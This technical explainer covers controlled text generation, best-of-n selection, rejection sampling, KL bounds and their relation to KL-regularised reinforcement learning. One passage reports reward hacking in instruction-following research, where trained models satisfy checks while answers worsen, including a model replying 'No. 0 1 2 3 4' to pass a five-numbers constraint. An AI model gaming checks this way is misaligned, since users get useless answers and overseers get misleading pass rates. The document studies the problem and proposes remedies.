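A target distribution can also specify proportions. GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50%, and training raised the share to about 36%. In another run, they set targets of 40% scientists and 40% artists. The share of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, and the share of artists from 10% to about 32%.

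A scorer that rates each biography separately can't represent a target such as making half the biographies about women. Selection can still meet that target if the program flips a coin to decide whether the next biography should be about a woman, then samples until it gets one that fits. With an accurate classifier, the expected share is exactly half, and each biography takes about seven samples on average. Training would require less computation per text but, on these results, would meet the target less exactly.

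### Guaranteed constraints

Fine-tuning alone can't guarantee that a model will never break a rule. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary training lowers the probability of a forbidden word but never makes it exactly zero. Blocking the word at every step guarantees its absence, but it changes the relative frequencies of the remaining texts.

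They also prove a more general limit. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, then for some language models and easily checked constraints, no efficient token-by-token model has the ideal distribution p. The proof uses a model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, which is easy to check. To write only puzzles with correct solutions, in the right proportions, a token-by-token model would have to compute, before it finished writing a puzzle, which puzzles are solvable.

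Their method, GUARD, trains a model a′ to approximate p and then rejects any of its texts that fail. The final output follows a distribution p′ that always meets the constraint. Its distance from the ideal satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, a') = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') - \log(\text{acceptance rate})$$

The left side measures the error in training. The equation splits this error into the distortion that remains after rejection and the waste from rejected samples. Neither part can be negative, so reducing the total error lowers the maximum of each.

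In one test, the small model Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing" in 30 tokens of text. Without training, 0.23% of samples passed, or one in 435. After training, 41.6% passed, so GUARD needed between two and three attempts on average. In another test, GPT-2 had to give a very positive ending to a story that began badly, and training raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. The variety of the accepted texts stayed close to that of the ideal distribution.

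Prompting was an alternative that took less compute. When Kim and colleagues asked Gemma to include the word "amazing", many more samples did, but the word clustered near the beginning and the texts were more alike. They got the best results by starting the training from the prompted model, which produced enough successful samples to learn from.

The guarantee covers only what the filter checks. If a classifier accepts a sarcastic ending as positive, GUARD will return it.

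### Guiding each token

Token-level guidance is a compromise between retraining the model and waiting for a complete sample to succeed. A simple version multiplies the probability of each possible next token w by a classifier's estimate that the text will have attribute a:

$$\tilde{p}(w \mid x) \propto p(w \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, w)$$

FUDGE, CAIF and reward-augmented decoding all reweight tokens in roughly this way, with different scorers.

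Results depend heavily on the scorer and the task. Dathathri and colleagues used this kind of reweighting as a baseline for PPLM. For topics, it made every listed word 11 times as likely and scored 35.7%, more than twice the score for ranking plain samples. For sentiment, it scored 18.9%, no better than plain GPT-2.

GeDi and DExperts use small language models as scorers. GeDi compares how likely each token is in text with the wanted attribute and in text with the opposite one. DExperts raises the probability of tokens that an "expert" model favours and lowers the probability of those that an "anti-expert" favours. When Lorandi and Belz re-tested 12 control systems under equal conditions, GeDi produced the requested sentiment 91.2% of the time and DExperts 50.4%, about chance level. Most systems did worse than their original papers reported.

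Prior CTG, which fine-tunes GPT-2, was the best system for sentiment, at 92.6%. Simply asking Llama 2 Chat for the sentiment worked almost as well, at 90.7%. That result is also partly due to training, because its developers had used reinforcement learning to make it follow instructions, though not for sentiment in particular. Topic was harder, with 84.3% for Prior CTG, 84.0% for GeDi and 55.6% for Llama. When the researchers asked for a topic and a sentiment together, no system satisfied both much more than half the time.

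### Format constraints and newer models

More recent work on control often concerns requirements that a program can check, such as valid computer code or a reply with exactly five numbers. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of meeting such requirements without further training, mostly with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. One method was to generate ten complete texts, discard those that failed the check and return one of the rest.

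Their own method draws one token at a time, and rejects and redraws any token after which the text can no longer be valid. This can lead to a dead end. If no word may have more than five letters, every token of "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" is allowed, but there is no natural way to go on. The method therefore generates several texts in parallel and estimates at each step how much of the model's probability went to permitted tokens. A low estimate suggests a dead end, so the program drops that text in favour of a more promising one.

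| Task (score from 0 to 1) | One plain sample | Ten samples, failures discarded | Token rejection, one text | Token rejection, five weighted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| JSON documents | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Formal goals | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Text patterns | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

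Discarding failures helped on every task, but its benefit was limited for text patterns. If every prompt had the average hit rate of 57%, ten samples would almost never all fail. The score only reached 0.78, so the model must have been nearly unable to produce some of the patterns. Token rejection solved nearly all of these patterns, because it can force the model to produce sequences that it would rarely generate.

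Database queries are scored on whether they return the right answer. On this score, the advantage over ten samples was within the margin of error, because a query can have valid syntax and still return the wrong answer.

Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, describe a method that wastes fewer samples than ordinary rejection. When a text fails, their program records the opening that made failure certain and never generates that opening again, so the acceptance rate can only improve as the program runs. As with ordinary rejection, the accepted texts keep exactly the relative frequencies they had under the starting model.

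For ordinary instructions, developers more often train the model than choose among samples. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable requirements, and found that they could often produce a compliant answer when allowed more attempts. Best-of-n could select those answers immediately, while reinforcement learning could train the model to produce them more often. But the training doesn't necessarily carry over to other requirements. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with unfamiliar requirements, and showed that most models had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones.

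Training on such checks can also make answers worse. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with the share of satisfied constraints as the reward. On IFBench, constraint satisfaction rose from 27% to 45% on average, but answer quality, as rated by another AI model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Among the largest models, too, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. When required to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. *LIFT* (2026) likewise attributes reward hacking on IFEval and IFBench to their failure to measure whether the reply does the main task.

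To remedy this, Yoon and colleagues bring back the starting model's probabilities, which Khalifa and colleagues had built into their target. Before training, they have the starting model generate one reply to the request with the constraints and one to the request without them. They then record the probability per token that the model assigns to each reply given only the request. During training, a reply that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its probability per token lies between these two values. Above the upper value it earns nothing, because models can make text very predictable by repeating phrases. With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose only to 35%, but quality stayed at 4.6.

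Rejection sampling with the same checker would also accept "No. 0 1 2 3 4," but would return such a reply only as often as it occurs among the starting model's passing replies. Training that rewards only passing the check does little to keep such replies rare.

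## How much does each extra candidate add?

### Pass or fail

Take a prompt with hit rate p, so that one sample from the starting model has the wanted property with probability p, and assume the classifier never makes a mistake. Best-of-n then fails only if all n candidates lack the property. Each one lacks it with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

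With ten candidates, the chance of success is 18% at a hit rate of 0.02 and 89% at a hit rate of 0.2. The nth candidate helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which shrinks as n grows. At a hit rate of 0.2, the first candidate adds 20 percentage points, the fifth adds 8 and the tenth adds less than 3. At 0.02, the tenth still adds 1.7 points, nearly as much as the first. Reaching 90% takes 11 candidates at the higher hit rate and 114 at the lower one.

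The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so using an average hit rate across prompts can be very misleading. Suppose the hit rate is 0.4 for half the prompts and zero for the rest. Best-of-10 then succeeds on just under 50% of the prompts, because extra candidates don't help where the model never succeeds. Applying the formula to the average hit rate of 0.2 would give 89%.

### Scores on a scale

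A reward model gives a range of scores, so there is no single hit rate. We can instead replace each text's score with its quantile u, the share of the starting model's texts for that prompt that score lower. A text at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. Best-of-n still picks the same text, because it uses only the order of the scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) make this point about any rescaling that preserves the order in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study.

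If no two texts tie, the quantile of a random sample is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n candidates are below u, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the winner's density:

$$f(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same expression for how much best-of-n changes a text's frequency relative to the starting model. Best-of-n can make a text at most n times as common. With four candidates, the very best texts become four times as common and the median text becomes half as common.

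The win rate is the probability that the winner scores higher than one new sample from the starting model. A winner at quantile u beats a new sample with probability u, so we average u over the density:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n\,u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain this without calculus. If we draw n + 1 samples and give n to best-of-n and one to the starting model, each sample is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n has n chances out of n + 1 of beating the starting model.

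The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of the density. Under this density, the average of log u is −1/n, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table also shows the average rise in score when the scores follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Average rise in score |
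|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates raises the average score by about as much as going from one to two. A new candidate changes the output only if it beats all the earlier ones. The chance of that is one in two for the second candidate and one in 64 for the 64th.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a related limit. If the starting model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no method of steering can raise the average score by more than

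$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

At the divergence of best-of-64, this limit is 2.52 standard deviations, a little above the 2.34 in the table. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so the score can grow no faster than the square root of that logarithm. Scores with a heavier upper tail can rise faster because exceptional texts are more common.

Best-of-n also can't move far from the starting model at any practical n. Stiennon and colleagues went up to 2,048 candidates, which allows a drift of at most 6.6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment model drift by 10 nats during reinforcement learning, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per prompt to go that far.

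### Whose win rate?

The 98% in the table is by the scorer's own judgement. It follows from picking the highest score, so it would hold even if the scorer preferred texts at random. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) measured human preferences in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, then used a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. People preferred these answers to single samples from the same model 68% of the time.

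The difference from 98% is due partly to errors in the reward model and partly to disagreement among people. Because people disagree, even texts chosen by a very good reward model couldn't win 98% of human comparisons. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts, for example, they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Errors in the reward model matter more as n grows, because selection favours texts that the model overrates.

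### Other ways to spend the same samples

Rejection sampling with a minimum score stops as soon as it finds a good enough text. If a fraction w of the starting model's texts meet the minimum, finding one takes 1/w draws on average. Beirami and colleagues show that this method has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/w). To match the 94% win rate of best-of-16, w must be about 0.12, which takes only 8.5 draws on average but gives a higher divergence, 2.14 nats compared with 1.84.

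Rejection sampling thus has a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same number of samples, but a lower one for the same amount of drift. It also requires knowing the cutoff score for the best 12% of texts, which varies by prompt.

For long texts, it can help to choose among candidates more often, such as after each sentence. Suppose a text has 16 sentences with independent scores, and its overall score is their average. Good and bad sentences mostly cancel out, so overall scores vary a quarter as much as single-sentence scores. Best-of-16 on complete texts raises the average by 0.44 of a sentence's standard deviation. Choosing the best of 16 versions of each sentence raises it by 1.77 standard deviations with the same amount of generated text, but also moves the text much further from the starting model, to about 29 nats.

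*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses this kind of score and concludes that choosing among complete sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer. Sentences in real text depend on each other, so the advantage of choosing piece by piece is probably smaller in practice. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting block by block generally reaches a similar balance of score and drift with a tenth as many candidates. However, the scorer must be able to judge unfinished text.

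### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues, and many later papers, gave log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula is not exact because the derivation above treats quantiles as continuous, while a language model's outputs are discrete texts, some of which can be quite probable.

Suppose a model answers a question "Yes" or "No" with probability 50% each, and the scorer prefers "Yes". Best-of-n returns "No" only if all n candidates are "No", which happens with probability $1/2^n$.

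| Candidates | KL by the formula | Actual KL | Win rate by the formula | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 67% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80% | 72% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94% | 75% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 98% | 75% |

Once best-of-n almost always returns "Yes", adding candidates changes almost nothing. The divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising. The win rate levels off at 75% because a new sample from the starting model is also "Yes" half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

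In general, each text occupies an interval of quantiles as wide as its probability. If $F(y)$ is the probability that a sample scores no higher than text y, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns y with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The formula assumes that every text has a different score. The density $n u^{n-1}$ rises within each interval of quantiles, and the formula includes that rise in the drift. But all the quantiles in an interval stand for the same text, so the rise has no effect on the output.

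Ties between different texts have a similar effect. When an automatic check gives every passing text a score of 1, best-of-n with random tie-breaking approaches the starting model's distribution over passing texts as n grows. The divergence can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the hit rate. At a hit rate of 0.2, that limit is 1.61 nats, and the formula already gives more than that for 16 candidates.

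The error is small when repeated texts are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no text has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 64 candidates and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The formula should therefore work well for most long replies, but it works badly for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B model for the capital of France, the formula was already far too high at about 20 candidates.

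They also propose an estimate that uses ε, the starting model's probability of the winning text:

$$\hat{D} = (1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\right] + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

For a very improbable text, this estimate is close to the old formula. When n is much larger than 1/ε, it is close to log(1/ε), which doesn't depend on n. In the yes-or-no example with four candidates, the estimate is 0.50 nats, while the true divergence is 0.46 and the old formula gives 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of random examples, but they have no proof.

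Mroueh later extended the proof of the upper bound to tied scores and to infinitely many possible outputs. He also showed that the formula is exact when every output has a different score and the scores are distributed continuously.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bounded the divergence of soft best-of-n. This variant, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also studies, picks candidate i at random with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\lambda}$. A small λ nearly always picks the winner, and a large λ picks almost evenly. Adjusting λ controls the drift more finely than adding whole candidates does. For scores between 0 and R, the bound is

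$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-R/\lambda}}$$

As λ approaches zero, this bound becomes log n, which is looser than the older bound for ordinary best-of-n. With four candidates, log n is 1.39 nats, while the older bound is 0.64 nats.

The correction matters because comparisons of best-of-n with reinforcement learning often plot score or win rate against KL divergence. Papers that used the formula may have overstated the KL divergence of best-of-n, but they could not have understated it. Best-of-n therefore performs at least as well at a given KL divergence as those papers reported.

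### Near-duplicates

Extra candidates help less when they resemble each other. If a model gives the same stock reply 90% of the time, ten independent samples contain only one other reply on average, and there is a 35% chance that they contain none.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of samples when each pair of pass-or-fail results has correlation ρ:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

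At a correlation of 0.1, 64 samples are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of samples can be equivalent to more than ten. The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct samples, so it is only a rough guide to best-of-n, which needs just one good candidate.

The approximation is rough, as the earlier example with hit rates of 0.4 and zero shows. Results for a randomly chosen prompt have a correlation of 0.25, because one success shows that the prompt is solvable. Ten samples therefore count as 3.1 independent ones. Putting 3.1 and the average hit rate into the success formula gives 50%, which is correct. For 100 samples, the same method gives 58%, but the true figure is still 50%.

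### Choosing the temperature

Raising the temperature makes the candidates more varied, but eventually worse. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured this trade-off for four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

At temperature 0, a model always gives the same answer, so 64 candidates are no better than one. If that answer is right, the hit rate starts at 100% and falls as the temperature rises. If it is wrong, the hit rate starts at zero, rises to a single peak and then falls. Nearly all the questions followed one of these two patterns.

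Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, points out that for a single prompt, the best temperature doesn't depend on n. If each candidate is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is correct is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is highest when p is highest. The extra variety from a higher temperature therefore helps only if it raises p.

The best temperature for a set of prompts can still change with n because prompts differ. In one of Jeong's examples, half the prompts are easy, with a hit rate of 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t, and half are hard, with a hit rate of 0.25 + 0.15t. For one sample, the best temperature between 0 and 1 is 0, which gives an average success of 42.5%. With ten samples, the easy prompts almost always succeed anyway, so it is better to raise the temperature to help the hard ones. The best temperature is then 0.67, which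 gives an average success of 99.0%, compared with 97.2% at temperature 0.

This matches what researchers have often observed. Jeong cites results for OpenAI's programming model Codex, whose best temperature was about 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) also found that the best temperature rises with the number of samples, though it changes little beyond 32. This doesn't always hold, however, and Jeong constructs a case in which the best temperature falls from 1 towards 0.42 as n grows.

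Since prompts differ, a system could also draw its candidates at several temperatures. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures for each number of samples. It beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Choosing a single temperature to suit the number of samples recovered much of that advantage.

Jeong, like Orly and colleagues, counts a prompt as solved if any candidate is correct. In practice, a reward model also has to score a correct candidate highest, and a high temperature produces more bad candidates that it could wrongly score higher, so it makes sense to tune the temperature with the actual scorer in place. Nakano and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.8 for WebGPT after human evaluations. They also note that reinforcement learning makes a model's samples less varied, which may be one reason adding it to best-of-n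 brought them little benefit.

### Measuring every n from one pool

To decide how many candidates to use, a developer needs to know the average result for many values of n. Drawing new candidates for each value (two for best-of-2, three for best-of-3 and so on) would take 2,080 samples per prompt to test every n up to 64 just once, and a single trial gives a very noisy estimate.

Nakano and colleagues describe a more efficient method. They draw one pool of N candidates and consider every possible group of k from it. Each group is a fair trial of best-of-k, so the average result over all groups is an unbiased estimate.

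There is no need to list the groups. Sort the pool from the lowest score to the highest, and call the sorted candidates $S_1$ to $S_N$. Candidate $S_i$ wins a group only if the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 candidates below it. If $g(S_i)$ is the quality of that candidate, the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, g(S_i)$$

The four replies to the dinner invitation had scores of −1.0, 0.0, 0.4 and 2.6, which we use here as the measure of quality. To estimate the quality of the best of two replies, we average the higher score over all six possible pairs. The top reply has the highest score in three pairs, the next in two and the third in one, so the average is (3 × 2.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.0) / 6 = 1.43. The estimates for groups of one, two, three and four are 0.50, 1.43, 2.05 and 2.60, so each extra candidate adds less than the one before.

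For a pass-or-fail check with c passing candidates in the pool, the estimate simplifies to

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If two candidates out of ten pass, best-of-5 has an estimated 78% chance of success. Putting the observed hit rate of 0.2 into the success formula would give only 67%. Over many pools, this shortcut underestimates success on average because the success curve flattens as the hit rate rises, so overestimating the hit rate raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

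The estimate is least reliable when k is close to N. At k = N there is only one possible group, so the result depends entirely on one candidate. A developer can therefore get a better estimate for best-of-64 by drawing considerably more than 64 samples or by averaging over many prompts.

The quality measure g should also come from a different judge than the scorer that picks the winner. Nakano and colleagues chose answers with one reward model and graded them with another, trained on separate questions. The second model's grades predicted human preferences well up to 64 candidates. They expected these grades to become too optimistic at much larger numbers, because the two models can share some mistakes.

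## Does picking the best sample aim at the same result as reinforcement learning?

RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty aims at the one distribution of texts that maximises its objective. Best-of-n produces a slightly different distribution. How much the difference matters depends on whether the scores are meaningful beyond how they rank the texts. In practice, RL training may also stop well short of its target.

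### The distribution that maximises the objective

For one prompt x, the objective J is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Writing out that divergence and moving the score inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

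$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof and notes that the same mathematics justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is hard to compute.

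Statisticians call π\* a tilted distribution. It multiplies each text's probability under the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If one text scores β points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A large β leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring text.

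### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Without the KL penalty, the optimal model always writes the top-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect scorer and a perfect search, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

Training with the penalty can be interpreted as Bayesian updating, which multiplies each probability in a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence, then rescales the results so they sum to one. In this interpretation, the starting model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the updated distribution, or posterior.

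When the reward is the logarithm of a probability, the tilted distribution is literally a conditional distribution. Suppose a classifier gives each text a probability q of being polite, and the reward is log q. With β = 1, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals q, so the tilted distribution is the starting model's distribution given that the text is polite. This triples the probability of a text with q = 0.9 relative to one with q = 0.3. With β = 0.5, the weight is q², so the relative probability increases ninefold, as if two independent judges had both called the text polite.

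Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. RL fine-tuning adjusts the weights to approximate the posterior. Sampling can reach it exactly by drawing texts from the starting model and accepting each with probability q until one is accepted. (If q is always 0 or 1, this is ordinary rejection sampling, and the target is the one Khalifa and colleagues used.) Selection and training can therefore have the same target, but best-of-n uses a different acceptance rule and produces a different distribution.

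Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method works because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation. Reward maximisation without a KL term makes text degenerate, and Khalifa and colleagues got comparable results by minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning. This is a good argument when varied output matters, but it applies less to mathematics problems, where one correct answer is usually enough.

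### The same four replies

In the dinner invitation example, the starting model gives each reply a probability of 25%. The table compares best-of-4, with fresh draws each time, to a tilted distribution. Both have a KL divergence of 0.59 nats from the starting model.

| Reply | Score | Best-of-4 | Tilted (β = 1.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "No." | −1.0 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| D. "Thank you! I'll see what I can do." | 0.0 | 5.9% | 8.5% |
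| B. "I can't come that day." | 0.4 | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| C. The courteous refusal | 2.6 | 68.4% | 75.8% |

The average score is 1.88 for best-of-4 and 1.98 for the tilted distribution. Replies B and D have similar scores, but best-of-4 makes B more than four times as common as D because B ranks higher. The tilted distribution makes B only 1.4 times as common as D and gives more probability than best-of-4 does to C, which scores much higher.

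If C scored 0.5 instead of 2.6, best-of-4 would return each reply as often as before, because the replies would still rank in the same order. But the tilted distribution with the same β would return C only 35% of the time.

### Scores on a bell curve

With many possible texts, the comparison is easiest when the starting model's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying that curve by $e^{s/\beta}$ moves it to the right by 1/β without changing its width. The KL divergence is then $k = 1/(2\beta^2)$, so the average score is

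$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \sqrt{2k}$$

This is the upper limit Mroueh proved for any steering method, so the tilted distribution does as well as possible. The table compares it with best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Matching β | Average score, tilted | Average score, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
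| 64 | 3.17 | 0.40 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

Best-of-n achieves 91% to 93% of the possible gain. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate matching β directly from n, under strong assumptions. For large n, this β shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{2\log n}$, so each further reduction takes many more candidates.

Scores vary less under best-of-4 than under the matching tilted distribution, a difference the averages don't show. A user who sees a single reply is less likely to get a poor one from best-of-4, but also less likely to get an outstanding one. Best-of-4 returns a text below the starting model's average 6% of the time, compared with 13% for the tilted distribution, and a text at least two standard deviations above that average 9% of the time, compared with 19%. Best-of-4 can make a text at most four times as common as it is under the starting model, while tilting has no such cap.

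In earlier experiments, average reward during RL fine-tuning rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues left this observation open, but the square-root formula may also explain it. The pattern would appear if scores followed a bell curve and the model stayed close to a tilted distribution throughout training.

### What the theorems prove

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that a method with a nearly optimal average score must also produce nearly the optimal tilted distribution, provided it drifts no further from the starting model than that distribution does. If the method's average score is lower than the tilted distribution's by ε, its KL divergence from that distribution is at most ε/β. This holds for any language model and any scorer.

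For the bell curve, best-of-4 is 0.11 nats from the matching tilted distribution and best-of-64 is 0.44 nats away. The gap grows with n, but as a share of the total drift it falls from 17% to 14%.

Their main theorem states that the two methods become equivalent for long texts. It assumes that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, ignoring the tokens before it, and that a text's score is the sum of fixed scores for its tokens. It also assumes that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length m:

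$$n = e^{m\delta}$$

Here δ is the drift allowed per token. As m grows, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero.

Real language models violate the independence assumption, though Yang and colleagues believe the result extends further. The number of candidates is a more serious limitation. At 0.1 nats per token, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 candidates, and a text of 200 tokens needs about 485 million. The theorem also guarantees only that the total gap grows more slowly than the length, not that it disappears.

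Yang and colleagues also compared the two distributions numerically for random models and scores. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between them did not exceed 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

The gap depends on how the scores are distributed, and in one case there is none. If u is a text's quantile among the starting model's texts, best-of-n multiplies the text's frequency by

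$$n\,u^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$$

This is a tilted distribution with β = 1/(n − 1) and log u, the logarithm of the quantile, as the reward. When no texts tie, best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum of a KL-regularised objective with that reward. Reinforcement learning on raw scores has the same kind of objective, but with the raw score as the reward.

### Optimising the win rate

Another choice of reward is the quantile itself, whose average is the win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, looked for the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence. By the derivation above, it multiplies each text's frequency by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where the constant c depends on the drift allowed. Its win rate is

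$$\frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{c\,(e^c - 1)}$$

Best-of-2 achieves a win rate of 66.7%, and the highest possible at the same KL divergence is 67.6%. For best-of-4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and for best-of-16 they differ by about 0.01 percentage points. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is essentially optimal for maximizing win rate at a given KL divergence. The result assumes continuous scores without ties, and it applies only to wins as judged by the scorer.

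Best-of-n is almost optimal for the win rate, but in the bell-curve example it falls 7% to 9% short of the best average score. Gui and colleagues prefer the win rate because they think comparing texts shows only which is better. Scores can be rescaled without changing their order, and they will still fit the same comparisons, but the rescaling can change which model has the highest average score.

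A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss is a partial exception, because the loss ties the size of a score difference to the share of judges who prefer the higher-scoring text. If that model of preferences is right, best-of-n loses information by ignoring the size of the differences. Gui and colleagues accept that the win rate is the wrong goal when scores have an absolute scale, since it counts narrow and large wins equally.

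Sriraman and Block found that the choice of goal also matters when the reward model makes mistakes. Earlier theorists measured performance by expected true reward and concluded that best-of-n is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead measured performance by win rate, and the reward model's error by how often it ranks two typical texts wrongly. They proved that best-of-n is then optimal if n is well chosen. They doubt that a true numerical reward exists when all the evidence comes from comparisons.

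### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with weights $e^{r_i/\lambda}$, does use the size of the scores. As n grows, its output approaches the tilted distribution with β equal to λ. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) gives a short proof of this limit for bounded scores.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves how fast it gets there. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the output of soft best-of-n is at most

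$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)$$

Doubling the number of candidates halves this bound, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. But the hyperbolic sine grows exponentially, so strong steering requires many more candidates. With λ at 0.5, the bound is 0.09 nats for 16 candidates, but with λ at 0.1, reaching 0.1 nats takes about 55,000.

A more general version of the bound applies to the bell curve. It guarantees that soft best-of-n is within 0.1 nats of the tilted distribution with 25 candidates when its drift matches that of best-of-4, and with about 5,400 when its drift matches that of best-of-64. Fewer candidates may be enough. Even so, closely matching the optimum of RL can take many more samples than ordinary best-of-n needs for a similar average score.

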